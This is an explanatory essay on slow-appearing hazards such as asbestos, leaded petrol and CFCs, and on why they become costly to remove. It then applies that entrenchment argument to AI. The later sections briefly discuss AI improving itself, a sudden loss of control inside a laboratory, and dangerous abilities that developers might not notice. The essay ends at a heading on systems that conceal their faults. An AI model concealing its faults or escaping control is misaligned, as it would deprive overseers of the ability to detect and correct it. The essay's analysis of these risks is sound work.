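When a study finds no statistically significant difference between two groups, readers often conclude that there is no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) described this mistake as a far greater problem than making too much of a significant but trivial result. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticised one study's conclusion that removing the adenoids does not prevent ear infections. The study's confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, included an 18-point reduction in the risk.

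A negative result is more reassuring the less likely it would be if the harm were real. In the factory with a tenth of its expected deaths after year 20, the chance of seeing fewer than 10 deaths is 97% if the work is harmless and 95% if it is harmful. Someone who began with even odds should now be 51% confident that the work is harmless, so the study was of little use. If all the expected deaths fell after year 20, the two chances would be 97% and 46%, and confidence should rise to 68%, which makes the result real but weak evidence of safety.

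Some observations are nearly worthless as evidence of safety because they would be the same whether or not the hazard was real. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, workers pointed out that retired colleagues with 20 or 30 years in the factory came to the annual pensioners' party in good health. Gee and Greenberg call this reasoning the "pensioners' party fallacy", because it leaves out the workers whom the dust had killed. Lucy Deane had already noted in 1898 that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who appear to thrive.

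In other cases, nobody has looked for evidence of harm. Britain's agriculture ministry assumed that cows did not pass mad cow disease to their calves. Research to check this began in 1989, three years after the disease was discovered, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on. No survey ever established how many infected cattle without symptoms entered the food chain. According to the European Environment Agency, the government kept citing the absence of evidence throughout this period.

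Negative studies can still be informative. Under IARC's (2019) rules for reviewing carcinogens, they should be large enough to give precise estimates, compare people whose exposures differ enough, and allow enough time for an effect to appear. Several good studies should agree and show no tendency for risk to rise with dose. Together, they should give a narrow confidence interval with an upper limit close to the normal risk.

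A small study can miss a large increase in risk. If 5 deaths are expected and 5 are observed, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 2.3 times the normal risk, so the study cannot rule out a doubling. With 100 expected and 100 observed, the interval is about 0.8 to 1.2.

IARC holds that follow-up substantially shorter than about 30 years cannot provide evidence that something does not cause cancer. Even with longer follow-up, a finding of no cancer risk applies only to the cancers, doses and groups of people studied. The 1965 Rochdale results could not have met the follow-up standard, and neither could a study of any product introduced in the last two decades. Studies of human cancer therefore cannot yet show that these newer products are safe, though this does not mean they are dangerous.

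### Ways to detect harm sooner

One way to learn about a slow disease before patients appear is to watch for milder or quicker effects. The European Environment Agency lists asbestos, benzene, radiation and several other hazards whose immediate effects became known well before their slower ones, sometimes many decades before. But mad cow disease and CFCs gave no such early sign, so the absence of quick effects is weak evidence that a hazard has no slow ones.

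**Biomarkers** are measurable signs in the body of exposure or early damage. A 2019 report by IARC's advisers describes them as a way to connect laboratory findings with people when a substance is too new for ordinary health studies. Needleman used lead in teeth for this purpose. The speckled blood cells of 1925 didn't help because the examiners missed their meaning. Researchers first have to establish what a marker predicts, which can take decades of follow-up when the disease takes 40 years to develop.

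Animal tests save time because rats live only two or three years. Most known human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals also cause cancer in at least one animal species, according to IARC, and in some cases the animal results came first. In 1911, experiments on rats gave reason to suspect that asbestos dust was harmful, and British factory officials pressed for better ventilation in response. By mid-century, the asbestos industry also had two American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice, but did not publish them.

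Animal tests have also delayed action when officials demanded them as proof. Cancer specialists once expected to reproduce a tumour in animals before accepting its cause, and according to IARC's history of its methods, this expectation hindered the identification of tobacco smoke as a hazard. Similarly, opponents of controls on benzene pointed to the lack of evidence from animals, although it was already known to cause cancer in people. No animal test of CFCs, however long, would have revealed their effect on ozone.

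Knowing how CFCs could destroy ozone made it possible to warn about them 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Knowing which properties make asbestos fibres dangerous also helped people assess the substitutes. In 1979 HSE predicted that other fibres could cause cancer too if they were long, durable and thin enough to inhale, and IARC later confirmed this for some synthetic mineral fibres. Manufacturers can make glass fibre and mineral wool thicker and less durable in the body, which appears to make them much less hazardous.

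IARC now allows its experts to classify a substance as probably carcinogenic before there is a single human case, if its mechanism places it in a class that includes known or probable human carcinogens. But an incomplete account of the mechanism can mislead, as ozone forecasts did when they left out reactions on polar clouds. How asbestos causes cancer is still unclear.

Registers of exposed people shorten the research once a disease appears, as a union's membership lists did for Selikoff, but they do not make the disease appear sooner. At Rochdale, the company owned the records. Its medical officer told Selikoff in 1971 about several mesotheliomas that the published studies had left out. Tweedale reports that an earlier medical officer had resigned partly because the company refused to let him publish such cases.

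A register also misses people nobody thought to list. Most studies of asbestos cancer focused on factories instead of users, which Peto later called a "stupid mistake". For lead in petrol or CFCs, a register would have had to list the whole population.

Keeping such records for decades also costs money long before anyone benefits. Gee and Greenberg propose compensating victims as soon as a harm becomes known, partly to encourage people to record their exposures accurately. This would improve the records for hazards already recognised, but for a new hazard, an employer or a government would have to start the register while the product still appeared safe.

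## How a hazard becomes costly to remove

An entrenched hazard is hard to remove for physical, economic and political reasons, which call for different remedies. Governments can pay to replace lead pipes, for example, but spending does little about a company that disputes the evidence.

### Asbestos, lead and CFCs still in place

In May 2000 the family of a senior British surgeon won £1.15 million after he died of mesothelioma at 47. Gee and Greenberg report that he had breathed blue asbestos from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under Middlesex Hospital, where he trained between 1966 and 1973.

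Much of the asbestos in public buildings is still there. In a survey England's Department for Education published in 2019, about 81% of participating state schools reported having some. British law requires whoever is responsible for a workplace or public building to find the asbestos and manage it, but not to remove it if it is in good condition. American schools have had similar duties since 1986. Careless removal releases far more fibres than intact asbestos does, so leaving it alone can be safer for now. But every later owner, electrician and plumber then has to know where it is.

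Few governments have set a date for removing all asbestos. Poland aims to finish by 2032. In 2019 the Dutch senate rejected a ban on asbestos roofs, partly because of the cost to owners. In 2022 a committee of British MPs recommended a 40-year deadline for some 300,000 non-domestic buildings, but the government declined to set one.

About 35 million American homes still have lead paint, according to a 2018–19 federal survey. Lead also remains in service lines, the narrow pipes that connect water mains to buildings. EPA's *2025 Update to the 7th Drinking Water Infrastructure Needs Survey and Assessment* puts the number of lead service lines at 4 million, compared with about 9 million in its previous estimate. States had reported 3 million, and EPA predicted another million among lines of unknown material. It assumed that lead was as common among each state's unknown lines as among its known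 ones. If a state sent no data for a water system, EPA assumed the system had no lead lines.

The environmental group NRDC questions both assumptions in *The EPA Now Says There Aren't 9 Million Lead Pipes* and points out that more than 24 million lines are made of unknown material. If a quarter of those were lead, the total would be back at 9 million. Lines without records are probably older than average, and older lines are more likely to be lead, so 4 million may well be too low. Part of the drop may also come from a change in definition, because the earlier count seems to have included lines whose only lead was a short connector.

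Under the 1991 federal rule on lead in drinking water, utilities mainly treated the water to reduce corrosion and tested samples from taps. After three decades, EPA concluded that this did not protect people well enough. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) requires utilities to replace the lead lines they control within ten years of November 2027, with extra time for some. EPA estimates that the new rule will cost $1.5 to $2.0 billion a year and produce benefits worth $13.5 to $25.1 billion a year.

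The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the utilities' trade body, expects much higher costs. It says replacement could average more than $12,000 a line, or over $100 billion for 9.2 million lines. NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out Costs Less Than You May Think* says AWWA counts some costs twice. Even $110 billion spread over ten years is $11 billion a year, which is less than EPA's lowest estimate of the benefits. At AWWA's $12,000 a line, replacing 4 million lines would cost $48 billion, and the $15 billion Congress set aside in 2021 would cover almost a third of that.

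Cost is only part of the reason lead pipes are still in the ground. Utilities and their customers pay much of the bill, while many of the benefits go to children who would otherwise lose IQ points and adults who would otherwise develop heart disease. Ownership is also divided, because householders often own part of the service line. Replacing only the utility's part can temporarily raise lead exposure.

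AWWA challenged the rule in court. It argued that EPA has no authority over pipes on private property and that utilities could not find enough workers to meet the deadline, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026). EPA replied that utilities have enough control over the whole line. The agency estimates that 98–99% of water systems could finish in time by replacing 39 lines per 1,000 connections each year, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*.

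The Trump administration has defended the lead pipe rule that its predecessor issued. In August 2026 it also published guidance for utilities, despite environmental groups' concerns (Willson, 2026, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*). A federal court was due to hear the water utilities' challenge to the rule on 30 September, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule Challenged by Water Utilities* (2026), and the case was still open in early October.

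CFCs in old refrigerators and insulating foam do no harm until they escape. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the remaining gas could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of CFCs but does not require countries to collect those already in products. A recycling plant can drain the coolant from a refrigerator fairly easily, but foam inside a wall stays there until someone renovates or demolishes the building. Since 2025, EU law has required the gas in certain foam panels to be recovered during that work.

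### Sunk investment, standards and missing substitutes

A country can find it expensive to stop buying a hazardous product, as well as to remove it from buildings and pipes. Economists explain this through *path dependence*, meaning that the technology people use today depends on the order of past choices as well as on its merits. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen when a technology improves or becomes cheaper as more people adopt it.

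Suppose builders can choose between two insulation materials. Material A is worth £10 per job to the first builder, and that value rises by £1 with every 100 jobs as suppliers and tradespeople learn to use it. Material B starts at £6 per job but would gain £3 with every 100 jobs. Nobody yet knows that Material A also causes a slow-developing disease that costs other people £5 per job.

| Jobs done with the material | Value of A | Value of A minus the harm | Value of B |
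|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £5 | £6 |
| 100 | £11 | £6 | £9 |
| 400 | £14 | £9 | £18 |

The first builder chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A keeps improving while B stays at £6. If the builders had known about the disease and had to pay for it, they would have chosen B from the start. If doctors discover the disease after 400 jobs, A is worth £9 after subtracting the harm, while B, which nobody has developed, is still worth £6. Even with a tax equal to the full harm, a builder would stay with A. Yet B would catch up after 100 jobs and be worth twice as much as A after 400. A ban or a temporary subsidy could support builders through the first 100 jobs, when they would lose money by switching.

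Paul David's 1985 study of the QWERTY keyboard added two causes: parts that have to fit together and investments that are hard to reverse. Typists learned the layout because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Leaded petrol was similarly hard to replace because carmakers designed engines for high-octane fuel, many older engines relied on lead to protect their valve seats, and refiners needed new equipment to reach the same octane without it.

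Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. They argued that when an alternative is much better, someone can usually profit by organising the switch. This objection is strong against David's example but weaker for pollution, because the people who would gain most from the switch are often not customers. A driver who bought unleaded petrol in 1960 would have paid more to protect other people's children.

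Past investment discourages change even when a better design is available. Suppose an old chlorine plant that uses asbestos costs $200 per tonne to run. A new plant without asbestos would cost $150 per tonne to run and $100 per tonne to build. If the old design also cost $100 to build, anyone starting from scratch would choose the new one, at $250 instead of $300. But the owner of the old plant has already paid to build it, and keeps it because running it costs $200 per tonne, while building and running a new one would cost $250.

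This is one reason to give existing plants more time, as the 2024 US asbestos rule did for some chlorine manufacturers. Industry groups argued in court that the rule went too far, while unions and health groups argued that it did too little. In November 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed both challenges because none of the groups had shown the direct injury needed to sue. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, the court did not decide whether EPA had exceeded its powers, and the rule remains in place.

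A substitute may also be missing because nobody has had a reason to develop it. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for alternatives in the late 1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay several times as much for them. Once governments agreed on limits, producers brought alternatives to market within a few years. The *Conclusions* to the European Environment Agency's 2001 report call asbestos and CFCs technological "monopolies" and advise governments to assess alternatives alongside any new product. That would help most before the first product gets ahead of its alternatives.

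### Companies with revenue to defend

The directors of Turner Brothers failed to suppress Doll's findings on lung cancer because he did not work for them. Companies could more easily prevent research than suppress its findings, since they controlled the employment and health records that researchers needed. Makers of the lead additive had even more influence, because they paid for nearly all the research on it, including Kehoe's.

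Asbestos companies also faced little risk of prosecution. Britain brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules up to 1968, but later evidence suggests that factories were not obeying them. After television programmes in the 1970s about conditions at Cape's Acre Mill plant in Yorkshire, the local MP, Max Madden, complained that nobody had enforced the rules there. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, strongly criticised the factory inspectors.

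The inspectors may have preferred persuasion or had too few staff, so this doesn't prove that the industry influenced them. Whatever the reason, the companies paid little for the harm. Turner Brothers' compensation had hardly changed since the 1930s by the time Nancy Tait, a campaigner whose husband had died of an asbestos disease, helped to expose it. The widow of a worker with asbestosis, for example, received £1 a week.

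The government responded to the Ombudsman's report with an inquiry. In 1979, the inquiry recommended bans on blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn, and on sprayed insulation, which had largely gone out of use. For white asbestos, which companies still sold in large quantities, it recommended only a lower dust limit. Many specialists considered white asbestos less dangerous, but the inquiry still asked the industry to give up very little. The government acted on the recommendations after a 1982 documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked at Acre Mill for only a few months.

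The US EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and an appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not issue another ban until 2024.

Resistance protected the companies only for a time. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with victims' claims, though it was still profitable. Gee and Greenberg quote a former director who thought medical research, insistent warnings and rigorous dust control would have saved lives and probably the company's shareholders. But executives who admitted the danger in the 1940s would have borne the cost themselves, whereas most of the claims came decades later.

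CFC producers also resisted limits at first. In 1975 DuPont said in newspaper advertisements that the ozone theory was unproven and that the company would stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. In 1980 producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed EPA's plan to limit production. In September 1986 the alliance and DuPont publicly supported international limits.

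DuPont still did not accept a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would end production.

The timing suggests that the new evidence mattered, but so did DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Customers would not pay more for substitutes while rivals could still offer cheap CFCs, so a producer ahead in research could benefit from a treaty that bound everyone. This helps explain why DuPont accepted international limits before scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole.

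### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge thought that attempts to forecast better would often fail, so he advised decision-makers to assume that they might be wrong and choose options they could correct. A decision is correctable if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does limited damage in the meantime, and fixing it costs little. He also recommended keeping several options open instead of relying on one. On this view, a technology that looks slightly worse today may be the better choice if it is easier to abandon.

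When a harm is slow to appear, a decision has to remain correctable for at least as long as the latency period. Spray cans meet this test fairly well. Manufacturers could change the propellant, and the old cans would be empty within months, although the CFCs already released would stay in the air for decades. Asbestos insulation fails the test because a building can last longer than the 40 years mesothelioma takes to appear. Builders could have helped by putting insulation where later workers could reach it and recording its location. But these precautions cost money from the first day, and a builder who thinks the material is safe has little reason to pay for them.

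The main criticism of the dilemma is that it separates early ignorance too sharply from late knowledge. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that people know something about a technology from the start, including what its developers intend it for. The history of leaded petrol supports this criticism. In 1925 Henderson had already given his warning and sales had stopped, so change was easy, yet the government let sales resume. Nobody had yet shown harm to the public, as Collingridge could reply, but the officials had enough information to ask for longer studies first.

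CFCs are evidence against the other half of the dilemma, that a product is hard to remove once it is widely used. By the mid-1980s industries from refrigeration to electronics used them, yet richer countries ended production within about a decade. The dilemma is therefore better read as two common difficulties than as a law, and how hard late change will be depends on the product.

### Why CFC production ended faster than asbestos use

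In 1988, scientists generally came to accept that CFCs damage ozone, and richer countries ended production eight years later. Most experts came to accept in 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but Britain's full ban came 35 years later. Worldwide, CFC production had almost stopped by 2010, apart from some exempt and illegal uses, while asbestos production in 2007 was still 43% of its 1975 peak.

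| | CFCs | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few large chemical companies made most of the supply | Mines on several continents supplied factories in many countries |
| Substitutes | Often sold by the same companies | Mostly sold by competitors |
| Life of products | Months for spray cans, about 15 years for refrigerators, decades for foam | Decades for most building materials |

The small number of producers made CFCs easier to control. Five companies made all American CFCs in the mid-1980s, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. A government could check production at a handful of plants instead of inspecting every refrigerator. The illegal CFC-11 discovered in 2018 shows why this mattered, because it did not come from large, well-known companies.

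The longer a product lasts, the longer its hazard remains after a country stops installing it. If the existing units are evenly spread in age when installation stops, one-third of refrigerators that last 15 years would remain after ten years, compared with five-sixths of buildings that last 60. This explains why asbestos stays in place so long after a ban, but not why countries kept putting it into new buildings, since a builder can change materials without demolishing anything. Short product life helped to end CFC production, because owners of old refrigerators needed new gas for repairs for only a limited time.

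Substitutes probably mattered more, especially who sold them. Asbestos had workable replacements for many uses, such as glass fibre and mineral wool for insulation. But an asbestos mine cannot produce glass fibre, so a ban would close it and give its customers to other companies. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and keep many of the same customers by selling them substitutes. Governments in mining regions also had jobs to protect, which helps explain why Canada fought France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization.

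Geography also made international controls easier to agree on for CFCs than for asbestos. CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone layer everywhere, so every government had a reason to control production in other countries as well as its own. Asbestos mainly harms people near where it is mined, processed or installed, so a country could protect its own population and continue to export the fibre. There is no worldwide treaty to end its use. Russia, Kazakhstan and a few other countries have repeatedly blocked the weaker step of adding white asbestos to the Rotterdam Convention, which would only require exporters to obtain the importing country's informed consent.

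## The argument that AI could become entrenched before its harms are visible

By the time scientists generally accepted that asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs did serious harm, industries depended on them. Several writers fear the same will happen with AI, although they have different harms in mind.

### Who has compared AI to these substances

In June 2019 Jonathan Zittrain remarked, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," according to the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre he directed. He meant that machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, was already everywhere, though nobody had deliberately installed it, and that people might discover its bad effects only when it was too hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) reports that he applied the comparison to badly designed AI in health care.

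Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* explains how this could happen. People take on intellectual debt when they use an answer that works but don't know why. Aspirin, for example, dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until 1995. Machine learning adds to this debt quickly, because it usually produces answers without a theory to explain them.

Without a theory, it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual inputs. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Similar changes can reverse a system's classification of a skin lesion as benign or cancerous. Zittrain suggests that someone might make such changes to get an insurer to pay.

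Systems can also interact in ways nobody planned. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs. One set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the other at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. An unremarkable used book about flies did reach that price. These programs used no machine learning, and Zittrain expects thousands of interacting models to be much less predictable. He also worries that companies will be satisfied with answers that work, even without knowing why they work, and that public funding will follow the companies, leaving fewer researchers to find the explanations.

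A hidden flaw of the kind Zittrain describes, such as one in an image classifier, has no fixed latency period because it harms nobody until the classifier receives an image that triggers it. If the owner removes the classifier before then, the flaw does no harm, whereas a worker who has breathed asbestos remains at risk for life.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists lead, asbestos and CFCs with radium, tobacco, thalidomide and social media as things people initially thought safe. It concludes that developers should release AI slowly, so that flaws are found before they affect many people. Its AI example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but in which researchers found a weakness that lets amateurs beat it consistently.

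"Initially thought safe" fits CFCs but not lead, which was a known poison long before refiners added it to petrol. At the time, nobody could show that small doses lowered children's intelligence. A slow rollout would have exposed fewer children, but it would not by itself have revealed this harm. The record would have looked as reassuring as it did to Emery Hayhurst at the 1925 conference, until someone measured the lead in children's bodies and tested their intelligence.

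The writer Cory Doctorow has used the asbestos comparison for two problems. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he predicts that employers will replace workers with AI that cannot do their jobs. He expects that investors will then stop paying for unprofitable models, and that the models will be shut off after the workers have retired or retrained, leaving nobody able to do the work. In *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, he argues that programs written by AI may work when delivered but be hard to repair when the systems around them change, and that people will spend generations "digging that asbestos out of the walls". The first prediction depends heavily on his view that AI companies cannot become profitable, but the code problem would remain even if they did.

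Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) compares AI to PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) had already drawn lessons for AI from PFAS in an interview with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought the manufacturers for nearly three decades.

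Bogen expects some AI harms to build up in small amounts. A hiring system that ranks certain applicants slightly lower every time can do as much damage as one that rejects an applicant outright, but it leaves no single event for someone to notice and investigate. As with heart attacks caused by lead, researchers might be able to show that a group was harmed without being able to identify which individuals were.

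She is mainly interested in how governments regulated such hazards. In the 1970s American agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in 10 of every 1,000 people, and 10 million people receive a dose of 1 unit. That exposure will cause 1,000 cancers if risk is proportional to dose, but none if doses below 10 units are harmless. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences report advised agencies to separate risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it.

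Bogen argues that when an AI company declares a model fit for release, its choice of tests may already have determined the result. But she doesn't think better measurement will end disputes over AI, and she cites Ralph Nader's warning that ever more refined calculations can become a permanent excuse for delay.

### The argument in premises

These writers share an argument that applies the Collingridge dilemma to slow harms. It has three premises:

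1. Some serious harms from AI become visible only years after the use that causes them begins.
2. AI comes into wide use before those harms are visible.
3. The wider the use of AI, the more it costs to remove.

It follows that removal will no longer be cheap by the time there is decisive evidence of these harms. This conclusion depends on all three premises being true. Suppose 10 hospitals start using an AI tool that ranks patients by urgency, and the number of hospitals using it doubles every year. The tool has a serious flaw that takes six years to become visible. Removing the tool costs £1 million per hospital, mostly because staff have forgotten how to rank patients themselves.

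| Situation | Hospitals using the tool when the flaw is visible | Cost of removal per hospital | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises are true | 640 | £1 million | £640 million |
| The flaw is visible after one year | 20 | £1 million | £20 million |
| Only 10 more hospitals adopt the tool each year | 70 | £1 million | £70 million |
| Staff keep practising the old method | 640 | £10,000 | £6.4 million |

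Removing the tool at the start would have cost £10 million. If all three premises are true, waiting for the evidence makes removal 64 times as expensive. Changing any one premise cuts that later cost by at least 89%.

The argument also depends on people waiting for decisive evidence before they act. The United States restricted CFC sprays without such evidence, because chemists could explain how the gases would destroy ozone. We may not have an equally good explanation of how many AI harms would occur, which is Zittrain's point about intellectual debt.

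The argument concerns when people would learn of a slow harm from AI. Even if it is sound, it does not show how dangerous AI is or give a reason to expect such a harm, because a flawless hospital tool could spread just as quickly and be just as expensive to remove.

### Whether software is easier to withdraw and track

The comparison with asbestos has a weakness, at least for AI that one company controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, within a day, which nobody could do with asbestos insulation. Switching it off would also end the danger from the kind of flaw Zittrain describes, because no new input could trigger it.

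The objection is weaker when people other than the developer have copies of the model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that anyone can copy a leaked or stolen model, so its developer could not recall it. Programs that AI wrote also stay in use after the model is gone. In Doctorow's scenario, switching the model off causes the trouble, because the people who used to do the work have left. Hiring and training replacements can take years, even though an employer can cancel a subscription in minutes.

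A related objection is that AI use leaves records, unlike exposure to asbestos dust. A service can log each request, the version of the model that handled it and the answer. Irving Selikoff had to find exposed workers through a union's membership lists, whereas a company with good logs could almost immediately find everyone who had used a particular model.

Logs could shorten the recognition lag, but not the latency period. They record what the system did, but the harm may happen later and somewhere else. A hiring system's log might contain every applicant's rank but not how long each applicant stayed unemployed. Researchers would have to link the log to employment records to find out whether low-ranked applicants stayed unemployed for longer, and the applicants themselves might not know that software had ranked them.

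Evidence of harm can also be hard to obtain. The asbestos company at Rochdale owned the health records, and Bogen expects much of the evidence AI companies gather to stay private for years. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may leave no central record. Zittrain adds that people build models into larger systems and then forget them, while the training data goes out of date and the models become less accurate.

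He proposes a public "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, which would record where people rely on machine learning they cannot explain. For systems in wide public use, academic institutions could hold copies of the data and algorithms that companies now keep secret. Like a register of workers exposed to a chemical, the balance sheet would cost money long before anyone knew which entries mattered.

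### Whether AI has a stable dose

White asbestos was the same mineral in 1970 as in 1930, so a study of workers from the 1930s was still informative forty years later. AI models change every few months, and Bogen acknowledges that this limits her comparison, because small adjustments can change how safe a model is. She also notes that restricting a system that produces text can restrict speech, a problem that regulators of industrial chemicals do not face.

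Frequent changes to AI systems could help, because developers may remove a flaw before it does much damage, or even before they know about it. But they also recreate the gap in evidence that the delayed harm from asbestos caused in Rochdale, because a company may replace each version before anyone can tell whether it is safe.

For some harms, the version of the AI hardly matters. If doctors lose the ability to read scans because software does it for them, a better version of the software will not restore their skill. The relevant dose is the share of scans that doctors no longer read themselves, which a hospital could measure over many years. The objection is therefore strong against attempts to measure a particular model's danger the way toxicologists measure a chemical's, but weak against concerns about long-term reliance on AI in general.

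### Whether the cases are representative

Writers chose asbestos, lead and CFCs as examples because they went badly. The list in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* contains no technology that spread quickly and turned out to be safe. Such a list would look the same whether one in ten new technologies caused serious delayed harm or one in a thousand.

How much caution is worthwhile depends partly on the proportion of new technologies that have serious delayed harms. Suppose slowing a technology's introduction costs £1 billion in delayed benefits but prevents £30 billion of damage if the technology has such a harm. Slowing every new technology would then be worthwhile only if more than one in 30 had such a harm. The histories of lead, asbestos and CFCs help estimate the damage, but they cannot provide the proportion.

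A defender can reply that the argument depends on premises that people can check directly for AI. Measuring how fast a system spreads or how much it would cost to remove doesn't require knowing how often past technologies proved harmful. This reply seems right, but it implies that the histories, though useful for finding out what went wrong and what to look for, are almost useless for estimating the probability that AI will cause a similar disaster.

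The list also includes thalidomide, which caused terrible birth defects that were visible within months of exposure. Its West German manufacturer withdrew the drug about four years after launch. AI harms that appeared as quickly as these birth defects would not support the entrenchment argument.

### Whether AI spreads slowly enough for correction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still regard as normal technologies. Narayanan's slides on the work distinguish invention (such as a new language model), innovation (such as a code editor that uses it) and diffusion (in which people gradually adopt products and adapt to them). Tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful, so rapid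 invention need not mean rapid adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations change slowly. That would give people time to find and correct problems. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, they consider it normal to have an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining.

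Slow adoption is useful only if it is slow compared with the time it takes for harm to appear and for regulators to respond. A tool that takes 20 years to spread through hospitals gives regulators plenty of time if its flaws appear within two years, but not if they take 20 years to appear. World asbestos production peaked in 1975, 77 years after Lucy Deane's warning, and governments used little of that time to protect workers. Slow adoption in hospitals also doesn't guarantee slow adoption in offices, where fewer rules apply.

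A technology can therefore be normal and still become an entrenched hazard. Doctorow accepts both ideas, since he endorses Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI in the same post where he compares it to asbestos. The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, and mostly about whether institutions will correct AI's problems in time.

Other critics question whether AI will remain normal. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show they will keep resembling those of earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves very rapidly. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and that arguments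 about what AI cannot do would then no longer apply.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find. Two months later, they and their opponents wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology, and would spread gradually, until it could do virtually everything that top human experts can. They also agreed that AI should not yet have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.

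Both sides consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because people learn about its strengths and risks by using it. This is an important objection to slow rollouts, which delay some of the evidence along with the harm. Learning through use is compatible with a cautious rollout if people gain that experience where they can still stop using AI. One way to do this is to keep AI out of critical systems.

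### How a fast rise in capability would change the argument

With asbestos and lead, the harm became large only after many people had been exposed. A very capable AI system might cause a catastrophe while only its developer had access to it, before outsiders had evidence of danger and before the economy depended on it. In that case, the premises about adoption and the cost of removal would not matter.

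The likelihood of this is in dispute. In November 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors who took part in the joint article gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median estimates for when AI would reach the level of top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data, and other limits outside the laboratory, to slow AI's attempts to improve itself. They acknowledge that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve this.

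Slow public release would do little against a danger that arises inside a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and want developers to tell the public quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and test results. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. It compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the military prepared in secret and then overthrew an elected government.

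An entrenched system can also fail suddenly. The same work gives the example of the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when prices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion in value, and recovered, all in less than half an hour. Traders had spent years automating their work, but the programs' combined reaction to one large order took only minutes. In such a case, years of smooth operation encourage people to depend on a system without showing how it will behave under stress.

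Rapid progress would also weaken the evidence from past use. Three years of safe use in a hospital is some reason to trust a model, but a much weaker reason to trust a successor that can do things the old one could not. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, new abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so developers may not notice at once that a model has become dangerous. More capable AI might help researchers find flaws sooner, but they would need to check its findings.

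### Systems that conceal their faults

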